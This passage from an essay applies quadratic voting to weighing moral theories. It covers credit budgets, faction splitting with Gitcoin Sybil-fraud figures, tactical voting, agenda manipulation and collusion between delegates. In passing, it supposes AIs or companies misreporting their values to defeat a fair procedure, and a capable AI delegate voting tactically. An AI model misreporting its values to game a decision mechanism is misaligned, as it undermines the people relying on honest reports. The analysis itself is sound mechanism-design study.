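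To equalise those fractions, the wide system would need nine times as many credits. With 729 credits it could cast 9 votes on every proposal, or overwhelm a narrow system by casting 27 on a single one. Such a rule would also reward delegates for claiming to care about everything. The geometric argument for equal variance opposes giving wide systems more credits, because a theory that sets more options apart from the rest uses up more of its starting credit. Similarly, under an equal budget, a system that spreads its credits over more proposals has fewer votes for each.

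### Absolute prohibitions

Some theories forbid an act whatever its benefits, so they have no finite stakes to normalise. In Kira's choice of dinner, one view forbids eating pork under any circumstances. If she treated this as an infinite stake and calculated expected values, even a tiny credence in the view would rule out pork. Normalisation doesn't help, because an infinite stake divided by an infinite standard deviation has no definite value.

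A delegate with a budget can still fill in a ballot. Suppose the theory also mildly favours giving to charity. If the prohibition mattered 1,000 times as much as giving to charity, the delegate would cast just under 9 votes against pork and 0.009 for the charity. As the ratio grows without limit, the ballot approaches 9 votes against pork and none for the charity. An absolute prohibition therefore has about the same influence as a very strong finite preference.

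The drawback is that other delegates can outvote the prohibition, although under the theory being outvoted is never a reason to break it. The ballot is also hard to fill in when several proposals would break absolute rules. If one involves lying and another involves killing, the delegate has to decide how many votes to cast against each, and the theory may offer no guidance. A theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, like the one in Sophie's case, has equal stakes in all the forbidden proposals, so its delegate would divide the credits evenly among them. If a theory forbade any risk of killing an innocent person, its delegate might have to oppose all 81 proposals on a long agenda, and could then cast only one vote against each.

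Theories that leave many options unranked cause a different problem. Newberry and Ord note that, on one understanding, even a tiny credence in such a theory can prevent expected-value reasoning from ranking any options. Under a credit budget, the theory's delegate would leave the proposals it doesn't rank blank, and the other delegates would decide them.

### Credits in proportion to credence

So far, every system has had the same budget. When systems have unequal credences, handing out credits in proportion to credence gives unlikely systems too much influence. Someone with 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another might give them 90 and 10 credits. If each theory's delegate spends everything on the same proposal, they cast √90 ≈ 9.5 votes and √10 ≈ 3.2 votes, so the likelier theory has only three times the influence despite having nine times the credence.

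This can reverse decisions. Suppose the unlikely theory cares only about defeating a proposal, while the likelier theory supports it but would sincerely cast only a fifth of the votes its whole budget allows. The unlikely theory casts 3.2 votes against the proposal and the likelier one casts 1.9 in favour, so the proposal fails. If influence matched credence, the proposal would pass by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to 0.1.

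One fix is to make credits proportional to the square of credence. The two theories then get 8,100 and 100 credits. Since casting n votes takes n² credits, they can cast at most 90 and 10 votes on one proposal. Their influence is therefore 9 to 1, even though their budgets are 81 to 1.

The other repair is to give each delegate a separate budget. If the first theory has 90 delegates, the second has 10 and each delegate has 81 credits, the theories can cast up to 810 and 90 votes on a single proposal. Votes are then proportional to credence, as total credits are, because the square root applies to each delegate's spending separately. A theory's delegates gain nothing by specialising in different proposals, because each extra vote a delegate casts on a proposal takes more credits than the one before, so the same votes take fewer credits when the delegates share them evenly.

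The two repairs lead to the same decisions. Separate budgets are more like a parliament, but a theory with 0.5% credence would need half a delegate in an assembly of 100. Newberry and Ord suggest enlarging the parliament in such cases. Squaring the credences avoids this problem and requires only one ballot per theory.

### Gaining votes by splitting

If credits are proportional to credence, a value system can also gain influence by dividing itself. Suppose Nature splits into four factions with identical stakes, each with 20.25 of its 81 credits. A quarter of the credits buys half as many votes, so each faction casts −2, −0.5 and +4. Together the factions cast twice as many votes as Nature did alone.

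| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Four Nature factions | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8 | −1 | −8 | −1 | Fails |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4 | +8 | −2 | +2 | Passes |
| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +16 | +21 | Passes |

The building programme, which had passed by 3 votes, now fails by 1. Nature's payoff rises from 3 to 7 and Welfare's falls from 5 to −3, although nobody's values or credences have changed. With 25 factions, Nature would cast five times its original votes and defeat the repeal as well. If Welfare and Liberty also split into 25 factions, every vote total would be five times its original size and the original outcome would return. The result would therefore depend on which value system had split into the most factions.

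Splitting a budget into n equal parts multiplies the votes by √n. If the organisers gave every faction a full budget of 81 credits, splitting into n factions would multiply the votes by n.

Making budgets proportional to squared credences removes this gain. Nature has a credence of 1/3 and a budget of 81 credits. Each faction has a credence of 1/12, a quarter as much, so it gets a sixteenth of the budget, or about 5.06 credits. That buys a quarter of Nature's original votes: −1, −0.25 and +2. Together, the four factions cast −4, −1 and +8, as Nature did before the split. Giving each delegate a separate budget also removes the gain, because dividing Nature's delegates into four groups doesn't create more delegates.

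Both repairs assume that splitting leaves the total credence unchanged. If someone keeps discovering new varieties of a theory and gives each one some extra credence, the theory will gain influence under any rule. Companies that share an agent have no credences, so they would need to base their weights on something that splitting cannot increase, such as how much money each has put in.

### False identities in Gitcoin's funding rounds

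Splitting has been a serious problem at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. Gitcoin used quadratic funding, which sets each project's subsidy instead of deciding an issue by votes. As Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, the formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. The subsidy is the result minus the donations, scaled to fit a fixed pool of money. If a project's only donor gives $16, the formula gives (√16)² = 16, so there is no subsidy. If the same donor gives $1 from each of 16 accounts, the formula gives 16² = 256, so the subsidy is $240 before scaling.

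Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* lists the accounts that Gitcoin judged to be false identities and therefore barred from influencing the subsidies in five rounds held in 2021 and 2022.

| Round | Share of donor accounts excluded | Share of donations excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5% | 7% |
| 12 | 30% | 24% |
| 13 | 12% | 8% |
| 14 | 36% | 28% |
| 15 | 23% | 33% |

These figures measure how many accounts Gitcoin excluded, not how many were false. For round 11, Bernardineli (2021) estimated that 6.4% of users were false identities and that they diverted only 0.61% of the funding. For round 12, Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021) put the share of false users at 16.4% or 26.3%, depending on whether the estimate included accounts that Gitcoin had already silenced. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates the share in round 14 at 22%, give or take 3 points, so Gitcoin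 flagged about 1.6 accounts for every one that human reviewers would have judged false. The brief attributes the excess partly to a sharp cut in the number of accounts checked by hand.

According to the brief, a large part of the problem in round 14 was "airdrop farming", in which people donate in the hope that projects will later give donors free tokens. These people weren't trying to capture the subsidy, but their extra accounts still distorted the subsidies.

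In round 15, excluding the suspect accounts lowered the subsidies of 26 projects and raised those of 68 others by more than $1,000 each. Gitcoin considered this consistent with a few bad actors diverting money from many projects. Its investigators also identified a ring of 33 projects with about $250,000 in subsidies.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concave is the New Linear* that charging a constant fee for each account doesn't stop people from gaining votes by splitting their tokens across accounts. They study online organisations where people vote with tokens and anyone can open new accounts, or wallets. Suppose a wallet with w tokens casts √w votes and each wallet has a one-token fee. A holder of 10,000 tokens who uses one wallet has about 100 votes. The best strategy is to open 5,000 wallets, spend half the tokens on fees and leave one token in each wallet, which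 gives 5,000 votes. Someone with twice as many tokens can get twice as many votes this way, so the square root no longer limits large holders.

Bennett and colleagues also applied a quadratic rule to 50 past proposals from five such organisations. They calculated that an attacker who split their holdings across wallets in the most effective way would have multiplied their votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. A fee that rose with each extra wallet could stop this, but only if the organisers could tell which wallets belonged to the same person.

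A quadratic rule is meant to limit the power of rich token holders, so votes in proportion to wealth defeat its purpose. But equal say between moral theories requires influence in proportion to credence. Squared-credence budgets can therefore allow the proportional result that splitting would otherwise produce, while the quadratic rule still governs how each system divides its votes between issues.

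A person weighing theories can also see when two of them are copies. Copies can be harder to spot among parties that share an agent, since a company can set up subsidiaries. If the parties' weights depend on how much money they contribute, squaring those weights removes the gain from splitting into several parties, so nobody has to find out who owns what.

### What makes two value systems distinct

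Newberry and Ord give an example in which the way someone counts theories decides what they do. The person has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10% in egoism. If they follow the single most likely theory, they follow egoism, because each variety of utilitarianism has only 9%. In a moral parliament, it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism as a whole or nine represent each variety, as long as the varieties agree on the choice.

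If credits are proportional to credence, a value system's influence depends on how many theories it counts as. Utilitarianism has 3 times the influence of egoism if it counts as one theory, and about 9.5 times if it counts as ten. If credits are proportional to squared credence, it has 9 times the influence either way.

The proviso about having the same views is important, however. Suppose two systems have equal credence, each cares about a different proposal, and each has 81 credits, so each casts 9 votes on its own proposal. If the decision-maker treats them as a single system that cares equally about both, its credence is twice as large and its squared-credence budget is four times as large, or 324 credits. That buys about 12.7 votes on each proposal, 41% more than before. Squared credences remove the reward for splitting into copies, but they reward combining systems with different concerns.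 (Distinct systems could get the same increase by agreeing to vote for each other's proposals, which is a form of collusion.)

So the decision-maker still needs a rule for what counts as one system. A reasonable test is whether the views share a common scale. Views that measure value in the same units, like the two views about the meat subsidy, can be averaged directly, and it would be odd to ignore their shared scale by giving them separate budgets. Averaging views without a common scale would require an arbitrary exchange rate, so they should remain separate. The drawback of this test is that someone unsure whether two theories share a scale will also be unsure how many votes to give them.

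Gitcoin's later rule relies on similarity between donors instead. Miller and colleagues argue that false identities are an extreme case of a wider problem, since real people who look after one another's interests can distort quadratic funding in much the same way. Their rule sorts donors into social groups and raises a project's subsidy only when members of different groups support it. Suppose 16 people each give $1 to a project. If they all belong only to the same group, the project gets no subsidy. If eight belong to one group and eight to another, it can claim $16 before scaling, compared with $240 under the original formula. Gitcoin used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds that followed its introduction in late 2023.

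Gitcoin treated the donors to each project as a group, so people who supported the same projects counted as similar. All eight volunteer organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the new rule distributed money better, but one complained that it penalised people who had independently concluded that the same projects were good.

The same objection applies more strongly to moral theories. Kantians and utilitarians may both condemn a policy of torture for unrelated reasons, and a person who gives credence to both theories should count that agreement in full. A discount for similar ballots would treat the two theories as partial duplicates. Credence already limits the influence of a group of related theories, so discounting their agreement is unnecessary.

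## Whether one value system can gain by tactical voting or control of the agenda

Whatever the size of its budget, a delegate gets more from its credits by spending them where its votes could change the outcome. A delegate that votes sincerely spends its credits as if one more vote were equally likely to matter on every proposal. A delegate that knows where votes are more likely to matter can vote tactically, and one that decides what comes to a vote can make the others waste their credits.

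### Votes follow the odds as well as the stakes

If the pivotal chance, p, differs between proposals, the reasoning behind the sincere ballot makes votes proportional to p × s, where s is the delegate's stake, instead of s alone:

votes on a proposal = √B × (p × s) ÷ √(sum of the squares of p × s over all proposals)

Such a ballot reflects both how much a system cares and how close it expects each vote to be. Four votes might come from a stake of 4, or from a stake of 8 where an extra vote is half as likely to decide the outcome. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) derives a similar condition for people who vote with tokens. A voter who knows how the other token holders have spread their votes can calculate the most profitable way to spread their own.

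In the running example, Welfare and Liberty sincerely give the land reserve 5 votes between them, so it would pass without Nature's help. Nature's sincere ballot puts 64 of its 81 credits there. Its delegate could instead use the same 81 credits (64 + 1 + 16) to cast −8 votes on the building programme, −1 on the repeal and +4 on the reserve. The formula gives this ballot if an extra vote on the building programme is four times as likely to matter as one on the reserve, and twice as likely as one on the repeal.

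| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature (tactical) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8 | −1 | −8 | −1 | Fails |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4 | +8 | −1 | +3 | Passes |
| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +4 | +9 | Passes |

The payoffs to Welfare, Liberty and Nature change from 5, 11 and 3 to −3, 12 and 7. Welfare can't save the programme even if it anticipates this. Its whole budget buys 9 votes, which only ties with the 9 against, and a tied proposal fails.

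Nature can do better still if it knows exactly how the others will vote. It can then work out how many votes would change the result on each proposal, and the credits needed are the square of that number. Stopping the building programme takes seven votes, or 49 credits, and stopping the repeal takes four votes, or 16 credits, for a total of 65. The reserve passes without Nature's votes. The other two delegates have similar opportunities. The table shows the results when one delegate votes tactically and the other two vote sincerely.

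| Tactical delegate | Its votes on programme, repeal and reserve | What passes | Welfare | Liberty | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All three | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Welfare | +5.3, −7.2, 0 | Programme and reserve | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Liberty | −5, +6, +4 | Repeal and reserve | −3 | 12 | 7 |
| Nature | −7.5, −4.5, +2 | Reserve only | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In each case the tactical delegate gets the best possible result for its value system. Sincere voting is therefore a poor choice for any delegate that expects the others to be sincere and knows their stakes.

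### Giving up on likely losers

If voters consider their chances of winning, quadratic voting discourages them from voting for options that seem bound to lose. Georgescu and colleagues give an example in which voters pay money for votes. One voter values option X at 40 and option Y at 30, while another values Y at 400 and X at 0. The second voter casts 5 votes for Y and 5 against X. The first would have to pay at least 50 just to tie, so it abstains, and the count doesn't include its preference for X.

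A worse problem can arise when voters choose among several rivals, because candidates everyone prefers can lose simply because nobody expects them to win. Suppose a legislature of 100 members must pick one of four leaders, and each member has 50 credits. Everyone prefers either of two experienced candidates to either of two newcomers. But the newcomers have attracted all the attention, so everyone expects the race to be between them. Sixty members cast 5 votes for the first newcomer and 5 against the second, and the other forty do the reverse. The first newcomer wins with 60 × 5 − 40 × 5 = 100 votes, and the experienced candidates get none. A member who switched to an experienced candidate could give them only about 7 votes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

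Eguia and colleagues find that when voters pay with money, every equilibrium approaches the efficient choice as the group grows, which would rule out this trap in large groups. That guarantee does not extend to credits with no outside use. A very small parliament is also less vulnerable, because one delegate can change the result. If two delegates backed the first newcomer and one backed the second, a single backer who switched would give an experienced candidate 7 votes and leave both newcomers with 0.

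With three delegates, supporters can still abandon a yes-or-no proposal that has enough support to pass. Suppose Welfare and Liberty would each sincerely cast 4 votes for a clinic, and Nature would cast 6 against. The clinic would pass by 2 votes. But if each supporter expects the other to give up, it expects to need more than 36 credits to win alone, instead of 16, and may prefer to spend its credits elsewhere.

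### Large electorates and small parliaments

Citizens in a large election rarely have the knowledge or the motive to vote this way. In *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, Kaplow and Kominers (2016) cite an estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in a few states and below 1 in a billion in others, but turnout varied far less between states than these odds did. Even in elections for state legislatures, the chance was around 1 in 15,000.

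Kaplow and Kominers doubt that people who turn out despite such a small chance of changing the result would then calculate how many votes to buy. Someone whose best payment is a few millionths of a cent might round it up to a dollar. If even a modest share of voters did this, their votes would far outnumber those of anyone who calculated carefully, and the results might look much like those of one person, one vote. So large electorates may escape tactical voting partly because voters don't respond to the quadratic price.

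The odds also do less harm when they are nearly the same for everyone, as in the large, evenly balanced electorates that Lalley and Weyl analysed. Votes bought with money then stay close to proportional to values. Credits weaken this protection, because a voter whose main concern is safe, as the reserve is for Nature, has credits to spare for close contests.

In a parliament of three, delegates face different odds even on the same proposal. On the building programme, Welfare faces a total of −5 from the other two delegates' sincere votes, Liberty faces +4 and Nature faces +7. A person weighing three moral theories knows all these numbers. A delegate that knew only that each rival had 81 credits would have no reason to think one proposal closer than another, so voting sincerely would be sensible.

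Overwhelming votes are also much more common when there are few voters. In Lalley and Weyl's model, where a lopsided electorate occasionally contains an extremist, the number of votes an ordinary voter buys is inversely proportional to the size of the electorate. An extremist buys about as many votes as everyone else combined. The range of values that makes buying so many votes worthwhile is inversely proportional to the square of the number of voters. With three delegates, any one of them with the right information can overturn the other two's sincere votes on both the programme and the repeal, even if its values are not unusual.

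*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimated how much large electorates lose when voters are unsure how values are distributed. People who favour the side that is expected to lose tend to think the contest is closer than their opponents do, because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others want. So instead of giving up, they buy more votes for their size, and their side sometimes wins when it shouldn't. On a single yes-or-no decision, a low chance of changing the outcome discourages both sides from buying votes, but it has more effect on the side that thinks the chance is lower.

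Quadratic voting's inefficiency never exceeded 5% in Weyl's examples, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the efficiency theorem. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, it was 4%, compared with 47% under one person, one vote. Majority rule did better in some cases. It was fully efficient when values followed a bell curve around an uncertain average, while quadratic voting lost up to 2.2%. These figures are approximations for large electorates that pay with money, and Weyl was roughly 75% confident in the conjectures behind them.

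Quadratic voting has a separate problem when it is uncertain what the proposals would do. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* shows that it can then do worse than a flat price per vote, because the rising price of each extra vote discourages well-informed voters from casting enough votes. This could matter for companies that share an agent and have different expertise.

### Stable ballots are easy to check and hard to predict

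If every delegate votes tactically, each has to anticipate the others. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots where no delegate could gain by changing only its own. The running example has at least two equilibria, and they lead to different decisions.

If all three delegates cast the tactical ballots from the earlier table, the building programme gets 5.3 − 5 − 7.5 = −7.2 votes, the repeal gets −7.2 + 6 − 4.5 = −5.7, and the reserve gets 6. Only the reserve passes, as under majority rule. Nature gets its best possible result, and neither Welfare nor Liberty has enough credits to pass the proposal it wants. The ballots are therefore stable, but the result no longer reflects how much Welfare and Liberty care about their favourite proposals.

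Now suppose each delegate puts all nine votes on its favourite. All three proposals pass, as they do under sincere voting. Nature could defeat the building programme only by moving all nine votes to it, and the reserve would then fail. Welfare and Liberty would also lose their favourites if they moved their votes, so these ballots are stable too. The rules of quadratic voting don't determine which of the two outcomes the delegates will reach.

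Some parliaments have no stable set of ballots. Suppose two delegates have equal budgets, and one wants two proposals to pass while the other wants both to fail. If either proposal passes, the opponent could do better by matching the supporter's votes exactly, since ties fail. If neither passes, the supporter could do better by concentrating its votes on a proposal where the opponent has spent less than its full budget. One of them always has a reason to change its ballot, so each would have to vote unpredictably.

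Georgescu and colleagues give an efficient test for equilibrium, which takes a complete set of ballots and checks whether any voter could do better by changing only their own. In their model of a single election with a fixed budget, the computation for each voter grows with the square of the number of options and the budget to the power 1.5, which is manageable for a computer. But the test only checks ballots that somebody has already proposed. It does not produce a stable set of ballots, show that one exists, or choose among several.

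Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, notes that there is no known efficient way to do this for games in general, even with only two players. Finding an equilibrium with a good outcome is harder still. These results concern the worst cases, so a parliament of three might be easy to solve by brute force. But they make it unwise to assume that delegates in a large parliament with a long agenda will find a good equilibrium.

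People may not need to find the best strategy to get good results. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey studied storable votes, where the best strategies are also hard to calculate. Their experimental subjects mostly followed a simpler rule, spending more votes on what mattered more to them, and the groups still did nearly as well as theory predicted. This is less reassuring for value systems, because a capable AI delegate might calculate the best strategy where a person would not.

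### Choosing what comes to a vote

A delegate who influences the agenda can gain even if everybody votes sincerely. Suppose Nature's delegate adds a fourth proposal, to close the city's hospitals. Welfare has a stake of −12 in it, and the other two systems have no stake in it. The squares of Welfare's stakes now add up to 81 + 144 = 225, so Welfare can cast only 9/15 = 0.6 votes per unit of stake.

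| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +4.8 | −1 | −4 | −0.2 | Fails |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −2.4 | +8 | −1 | +4.6 | Passes |
| Land reserve | +0.6 | +4 | +8 | +12.6 | Passes |
| Closing the hospitals | −7.2 | 0 | 0 | −7.2 | Fails |

Welfare spends about 52 credits to defeat a decoy proposal that nobody supports, and loses the building programme as a result. A tactical delegate would recognise the decoy and ignore it, but that is dangerous when ballots are secret, because a small vote from Nature would then close the hospitals. Welfare therefore has to judge whether Nature would spend credits on something it doesn't want.

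Decoys do more damage if delegates vote on one proposal at a time, because an opponent may have to spend credits defeating one decoy after another before the important vote. If the rules also let delegates cancel earlier decisions, a result may last only until the losing side has more credits left than the winner.

Suppose two delegates start with 81 credits each. The first passes a law by 7 votes to 6, which leaves it with 32 credits and its opponent with 45. The opponent then moves to cancel the law and casts 6 votes. The first delegate has enough credits for only 5.7 votes, so it saves them and lets the law be cancelled. The opponent now has 9 credits, enough for 3 votes, so the first delegate can reinstate the law by casting 4. The result depends on who saved credits for the last round as well as on who cares more.

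Splitting an issue needs no decoys or later motions. Suppose Nature's delegate divides the reserve into eight equal parcels and puts each to a separate vote. The parcels are worth ⅛ each to Welfare, ½ to Liberty and 1 to Nature. Nothing has changed about the land or what anyone thinks it is worth, but the sums of squared stakes fall:

- Welfare: 64 + 16 + 8 × (⅛)² = 80.125
- Liberty: 1 + 64 + 8 × (½)² = 67
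- Nature: 16 + 1 + 8 × 1² = 25

A delegate that votes sincerely with 81 credits casts 9 ÷ √(the sum of its squared stakes) votes per unit of stake, or about 1.005 for Welfare, 1.100 for Liberty and 1.8 for Nature.

| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8.04 | −1.10 | −7.20 | −0.26 | Fails |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4.02 | +8.80 | −1.80 | +2.97 | Passes |
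| Each of the eight parcels | +0.13 | +0.55 | +1.80 | +2.48 | Passes |

Under quadratic pricing, eight small purchases take fewer credits than one large one. Nature now spends about 26 credits on the reserve instead of 64, and uses most of the difference to defeat the building programme. The payoffs are again −3, 12 and 7. Seven is the smallest number of parcels that would have worked. A delegate could also do the reverse and bundle its opponents' separate concerns into one large proposal, on which strong support takes many credits.

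Experiments suggest that control over the order of votes matters much less. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studied storable votes in committees whose members each had one bonus vote. A chair chose the order, so the worry was that the chair could exhaust the others' bonus votes before bringing up a favourite proposal. In theory, members can do well by saving the bonus vote for whatever they care about most, wherever it comes in the order. The order can help the chair only by signalling where the chair won't use the bonus vote, so that others avoid competing with it elsewhere.

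In laboratory committees of three and four, the chair's advantage or disadvantage was always below 1%. Nearly 70% of subjects used the bonus vote on their top priority more than nine times out of ten. But the chair could not add, remove or divide proposals. Casella left control over the agenda's content to later work, but suggested it might matter little. The parcels example shows that it can matter a great deal under quadratic voting. Members of her committees also didn't know each other's values, whereas a person weighing several moral theories knows what each one values.

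### Remedies

Voting on everything at once, with sealed ballots, prevents delegates from draining one another's credits before an important vote. It also stops motions to cancel a law within the same session. For decisions that carry over between sessions, a rule could require a motion to cancel a law to win more votes than the law did. In the example with two delegates, the law had 7 votes and the opponent had enough credits for only 6.7, so the law would have stood. But under this rule, whoever passes a law first could add clauses that block an opponent's future plans. Sealed ballots don't prevent decoys or splitting, and they hide little from a delegate that already knows the others' stakes.

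Refunding the losing side's credits would make it less wasteful to support an unlikely winner. A delegate would use up credits only if it won, so the expected number of credits used per vote would fall with the chance of winning. If the chance of a near-tie fell in the same proportion, the two effects would cancel out, and votes would again reflect how much each delegate has at stake. That could help the experienced candidates in the legislature. It would not help a proposal that is almost certain to pass, because its supporters would still use up all the credits they spent on votes that change nothing. A refund also has no value on a single simultaneous ballot, because there is nothing left to spend it on.

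When delegates vote on proposals one after another, refunds also give a delegate a new way to drain its opponents' budgets. It could cast all nine of its votes against every proposal and get its 81 credits back whenever it lost. To win, two supporters would each need just over 4.5 votes and would each spend more than 20 credits. After three wins, they would have too few credits left for a fourth, while their opponent would still have its full budget.

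A neutral chair could refuse decoys and decide which proposals belong together. But a reserve in eight parcels might really be eight decisions, if it makes sense to protect some parcels and not others. A more systematic approach is to normalise with each combination of outcomes weighted by how likely it is. If the eight parcels always pass or fail together, splitting them leaves every system's variance unchanged. If closing the hospitals has only a 1% chance of passing, it adds about 1.4 to Welfare's variance instead of 36, and the building programme passes after all. The parties would need to agree on the weights before the proposals were known, or the power to set the agenda would shift to whoever chose the weights.

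A fixed procedure that fills in every ballot from the value systems' actual stakes eliminates tactical voting. A person weighing moral theories can use one, much as Newberry and Ord stipulate what their imaginary delegates believe. The procedure amounts to normalising the value functions directly, so companies or AIs with private values could still defeat it by misreporting them. If Nature's reported stakes were −8, −1 and +4, the procedure would fill in Nature's tactical ballot.

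Braverman's procedure acts tactically on each party's behalf, which is meant to remove the party's reason to misreport its values. Every party reports its values and receives a budget of tokens. In each round, a central program searches for the outcome with the highest weighted sum of values and charges each party for the loss its influence causes the others. Learning programs adjust each party's weight to get it as much value as possible from its budget. If the process settles to the point where a party could have gained at most ε from different weights, that party could gain at most 2ε by misreporting its values, given the choices the procedure offers it.

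The process may never settle, although anyone can check afterwards whether it did. The guarantee also takes the available choices and their prices as given. Braverman observes that market participants can profit from misreporting when there are few enough of them to influence prices, and a parliament of three value systems is a very small market.

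## Whether collusion defeats the scheme

Unlike tactical voting, which a delegate does alone within its own budget, collusion means that delegates coordinate their votes so that the same credits give them more influence. This works because the quadratic rule applies to each delegate's spending separately. One delegate needs 400 credits to cast twenty votes, but two delegates casting ten votes each need only 200 in total.

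### How much delegates gain by sharing votes

Suppose two delegates have 100 credits each. One cares only about a library and the other only about a bus route. If each spends everything on its own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If both instead split their credits evenly between the two causes, each delegate casts about 7.1 votes per cause, and each cause gets about 14.1.

The same reasoning works for n delegates who have B credits each and care about n different issues. Alone, each casts √B votes on its own issue. If they all spread their credits evenly, each spends B/n on every issue:

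votes on each issue = n × √(B/n) = √n × √B

Four delegates can double their votes this way, and 25 can multiply theirs by five. A hundred delegates with 100 credits each could cast one vote apiece on all 100 issues. Every issue would then get 100 votes, as many as its one supporter could have bought at a flat price of one credit per vote, so the quadratic price would no longer restrain them.

The gain depends on how much the partners' concerns differ. Partners with identical stakes gain nothing, because they already cast identical ballots. Partners who oppose each other on some issues can gain more than the formula gives, because they can stop spending credits to cancel each other's votes.

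Welfare and Nature are in that position. If both vote sincerely, Welfare casts 8 votes for the building programme and Nature casts 4 against, for a combined vote of +4. Suppose they agree instead that Welfare will cast only 4 and Nature none. The combined vote is still +4, but Welfare saves 48 credits, exactly enough to raise its vote against the repeal from 4 to 8.

| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature | Total | Result |
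|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +4 | −1 | 0 | +3 | Passes |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −8 | +8 | −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +8 | +13 | Passes |

Collusion changes the payoffs to Welfare, Liberty and Nature from 5, 11 and 3 under sincere voting to 9, 3 and 4. Welfare and Nature both gain, and Liberty loses 8. A well-informed Welfare could have forced the same result alone with a tactical ballot of just over 74 credits. With Nature's cooperation, it needs just over 50.

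The deal is weak because Nature gains by breaking its promise. If Nature returns to its sincere ballot of 4 votes against the programme, the programme fails by one vote and the repeal still fails. Nature then gets 8 instead of 4, while Welfare gets 1, less than if it had never made the deal. Welfare would be unwise to agree without some way to enforce the promise.

### Deals that leave every total unchanged

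Georgescu and colleagues study a cautious kind of collusion, in which the total vote for every option stays the same, no member spends more than before and at least one spends less. One of their two methods cancels opposing votes, as Welfare and Nature did on the programme. In their example, five voters use 157 credits to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, for a total of 3. Changing these votes to 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 gives the same total for 5 credits.

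The other method is a swap. If one voter has cast more votes on X than on Y and another has done the reverse, each can move a vote towards the option it had neglected. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a swap of this kind, or a longer chain of them, is available whenever the voters' priorities form a cycle and at least one voter in it has a gap of two or more votes between the options it swaps. They expect nearly all real elections to meet this condition. Swaps can help even when there is no cycle, as in this example with two voters and three options:

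| | Votes before | Credits before | Votes after | Credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 6, 5, −4 | 77 | 7, 4, −3 | 74 |
| Voter B | 10, 1, −1 | 102 | 9, 2, −2 | 89 |
| Total | 16, 6, −5 | 179 | 16, 6, −5 | 163 |

When voters pay with money, they collude to save it. With a fixed budget of credits, savings are useful only if the voter can spend them on more votes. If A and B put their savings back into the same ballots, A could enlarge its ballot by 2% and B by 7%. The gain is small, but neither has to help the other in a way that leaves it short of credits. Cancelling opposing votes saves far more, and the harm to outsiders comes from how the partners use the savings.

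### Collusion with money and with credits

Weyl analysed collusion in 2015 for a large electorate that pays money to vote on a single yes-or-no question. Colluders gain there for a different reason, which is that voters acting alone ignore what their votes are worth to others on the same side. Suppose three people acting alone would each buy one vote for a park. An extra vote is worth three times as much to the group as to its buyer, so the group does best if each member buys three votes, for nine in all. In general, a colluding group of M people buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

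Collusion can be very effective when one side is stronger on average and only the high price of buying many votes deters extremists from overturning the result. If M people split that purchase evenly, it costs 1/M as much in total, and together they also have more at stake. When there is an upper limit on how strongly anyone feels, even two colluders may be enough, provided that nobody suspects them. Weyl calibrated the model to California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage and found that 3 to 7 of the most extreme voters could do serious damage. He considered this hardly better than older voting mechanisms that two colluders can defeat.

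One obstacle to collusion is the temptation to cheat, since each member has promised to buy more votes than is in their own interest. In an evenly balanced electorate, members always have a reason to break the agreement. In a lopsided one the temptation is weaker, because once some members have bought half the votes needed to overturn the result, the rest have good reason to buy the other half. Even so, the Californian group would need nearly 100 members if each was free to defect.

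The other is the public's reaction. If voters suspect a plot, they expect a closer result and buy more votes. Weyl estimated that collusion among the 100 strongest opponents of gay marriage would then raise inefficiency from 0.058% to about 0.5%, and that it would take roughly a thousand to do substantial damage. These results rest on approximations rather than full proofs, though he was at least 90% confident in them.

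Georgescu and colleagues cite a more reassuring estimate from his work that a harmful coalition would need about as many members as the square root of the electorate, which would be a few thousand people in California. In the 2015 analysis, that estimate holds only if the public expects collusion and there is an upper limit on how strongly anyone feels.

When delegates vote with credits, they have no reason to hold back, so the M-fold gain disappears and three delegates with identical stakes can't increase their votes by colluding. Delegates with different concerns can still gain by sharing votes across those concerns. They are also still tempted to cheat, because a delegate can move its credits back to its own cause.

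The public's reaction is a much weaker check, since outsiders can only move the votes they have, not buy more. If Liberty learns of the deal between Welfare and Nature, it can cast 4 votes against the programme by giving up 3 of the votes it cast for the reserve. The programme then ties and fails, the reserve still passes, and Liberty gets 4 instead of 3. But Liberty can't save the repeal, which it cares about most. The other two have cast 9 votes against it, and Liberty's whole budget buys only 9, so it could at best tie.

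In a parliament of three, collusion doesn't require a large group either. Two delegates that spread all their credits evenly over three proposals together put about 10.4 votes on each, more than the third delegate can cast on any of them. If the two can agree on what they want and trust each other, they can decide all three proposals.

### Ballots that nobody can prove

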